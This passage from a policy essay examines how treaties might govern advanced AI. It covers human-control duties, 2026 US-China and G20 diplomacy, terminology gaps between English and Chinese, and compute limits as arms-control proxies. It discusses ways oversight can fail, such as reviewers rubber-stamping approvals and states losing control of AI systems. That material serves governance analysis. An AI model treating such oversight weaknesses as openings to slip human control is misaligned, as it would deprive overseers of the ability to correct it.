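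Legislation also takes time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If the time horizons METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that period. A regulator would need rules that still made sense for the models available by then, as well as the ones Congress had in mind.

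A domestic limit also would not bind a rival. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small would require slowing progress for much longer than the American lead would last, probably many years, and therefore probably an international agreement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sees some international benefit in domestic limits, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. But it defines pacing as controlling when AI "above a specified capability level" is developed, so someone still has to specify that level.

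### Duties of human control

A treaty might require people to keep control of AI, whatever its abilities. An inspector could check whether certain actions need a person's approval, whether operators can shut a system down, and whether logs record these approvals and shutdowns. Such a treaty avoids the question of what counts as AGI, and governments can support it without giving up their best models.

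A requirement for human approval is also easy to comply with on paper. An employee who has to approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. An inspector would find a complete record of approvals even if the employee had understood none of the decisions. A useful rule would have to specify how much time and information the person gets, and how often they reject a proposal.

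A state could follow every agreed procedure and still lose control of its AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

A rule requiring human control also doesn't address one of the main fears behind an AI race, that a rival will use the technology to dominate everyone else. A superintelligence that obeyed its government perfectly would satisfy the rule and might be exactly what other governments wanted to prevent.

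### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

Human control was nevertheless the main theme of the autumn's diplomacy. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel to discuss AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

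The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. If one side later let a machine make such a decision, the other would have no text to cite.

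Britain wants a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. Despite its title, the announcement does not define where the line is. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, and those could be more precise.

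Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that neither the United States nor China signed.

None of these statements, as published or reported, includes a threshold for AGI, superintelligence, computing power or any particular ability. That made them easier to agree on, and some of their promises do not need a threshold. Two governments can use an incident channel without deciding whether the system that caused the incident was AGI. They do need to agree on what counts as an incident, which may be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after the United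 States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies had to report.

### What the two governments call it

The American use of "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind could confuse later negotiations. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the executive order of 29 September changed the term federal agencies use but not the legal definition of AI. An American official who proposes talks on "Super Intelligence" may therefore mean all AI, including email filters, while a researcher who proposes a ban on superintelligence means systems far beyond human ability. In English, the capital letters and the space hint at the difference, but Chinese has neither, so a literal translation could lose it.

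Chinese official texts have an equivalent of AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally "general artificial intelligence". In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing it and preventing risks, and the next month Beijing's city government published measures to promote it. But the phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, the much broader category that the EU regulates, and these texts use it for a field of technology to develop rather than a threshold with legal consequences. If a treaty used "AGI" in English and this phrase in Chinese, the two versions could cover different systems even though the translation was reasonable.

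Negotiators could avoid much of the problem by leaving these words out of the operative rules. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP or 16 chips means the same thing in both languages, provided the treaty states how to count them.

### Whether proxies are enough

Arms control has often limited something measurable as a proxy for the real concern. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union worried about how much destruction the other side's missiles could cause. Their first agreement on strategic weapons, SALT I, instead froze the number of missile launchers, because satellite images showed silos but not the warheads inside. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile, so their arsenals grew within the launcher limit.

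The next agreement, SALT II, signed in 1979 but never brought into force, partly addressed this with a counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. The MIRI draft's presumption about unauthorised training works in much the same way, by basing the rule on a fact the parties can check instead of one they cannot.

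On this view, the lack of an AGI milestone matters little. The superpowers never agreed on what would count as nuclear superiority, but they still limited launchers. Scher and colleagues observe that numerical limits are common in international agreements because they prevent disputes over interpretation. States that want to slow dangerous AI could count chips and training runs without agreeing on what AGI means.

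The main objection is that AI proxies such as compute limits become outdated much faster than launcher counts did. A launcher could become more dangerous when engineers added warheads, but this took years of visible testing. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then after one year a fixed compute limit would allow models that would previously have needed three times as much compute. The parties would have to revise the limit constantly and reconsider each time how dangerous the permitted models had become.

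Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Otherwise, the old threshold would return and become more permissive every year. The country with better algorithms would gain most from keeping that threshold, so it would have a reason to block the revision.

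The parties could reverse this by agreeing in advance that the limit would fall by a factor of three each year unless both voted to keep it, so that a deadlock would make the treaty stricter. But the schedule could be wrong if algorithms improved faster or slower than expected. The matching chip limit would also fall below a single H100 within three years, and the treaty would then depend mostly on its restrictions on research, which are the hardest part to verify.

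Proxies are therefore most convincing for modest agreements. If two states promise to report large training runs or disclose where their biggest clusters are, an outdated threshold makes the promise less useful but not pointless. A decades-long ban on building superintelligence has much less room for error, because one undetected project could defeat it.

Such a ban would also need a way to end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once research on controlling AI has a years-long record of success and there is an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence. Neither condition has a numerical threshold, so although states could start the treaty by counting chips, ending it would require them to agree on a judgement about AI that nobody yet knows how to test.
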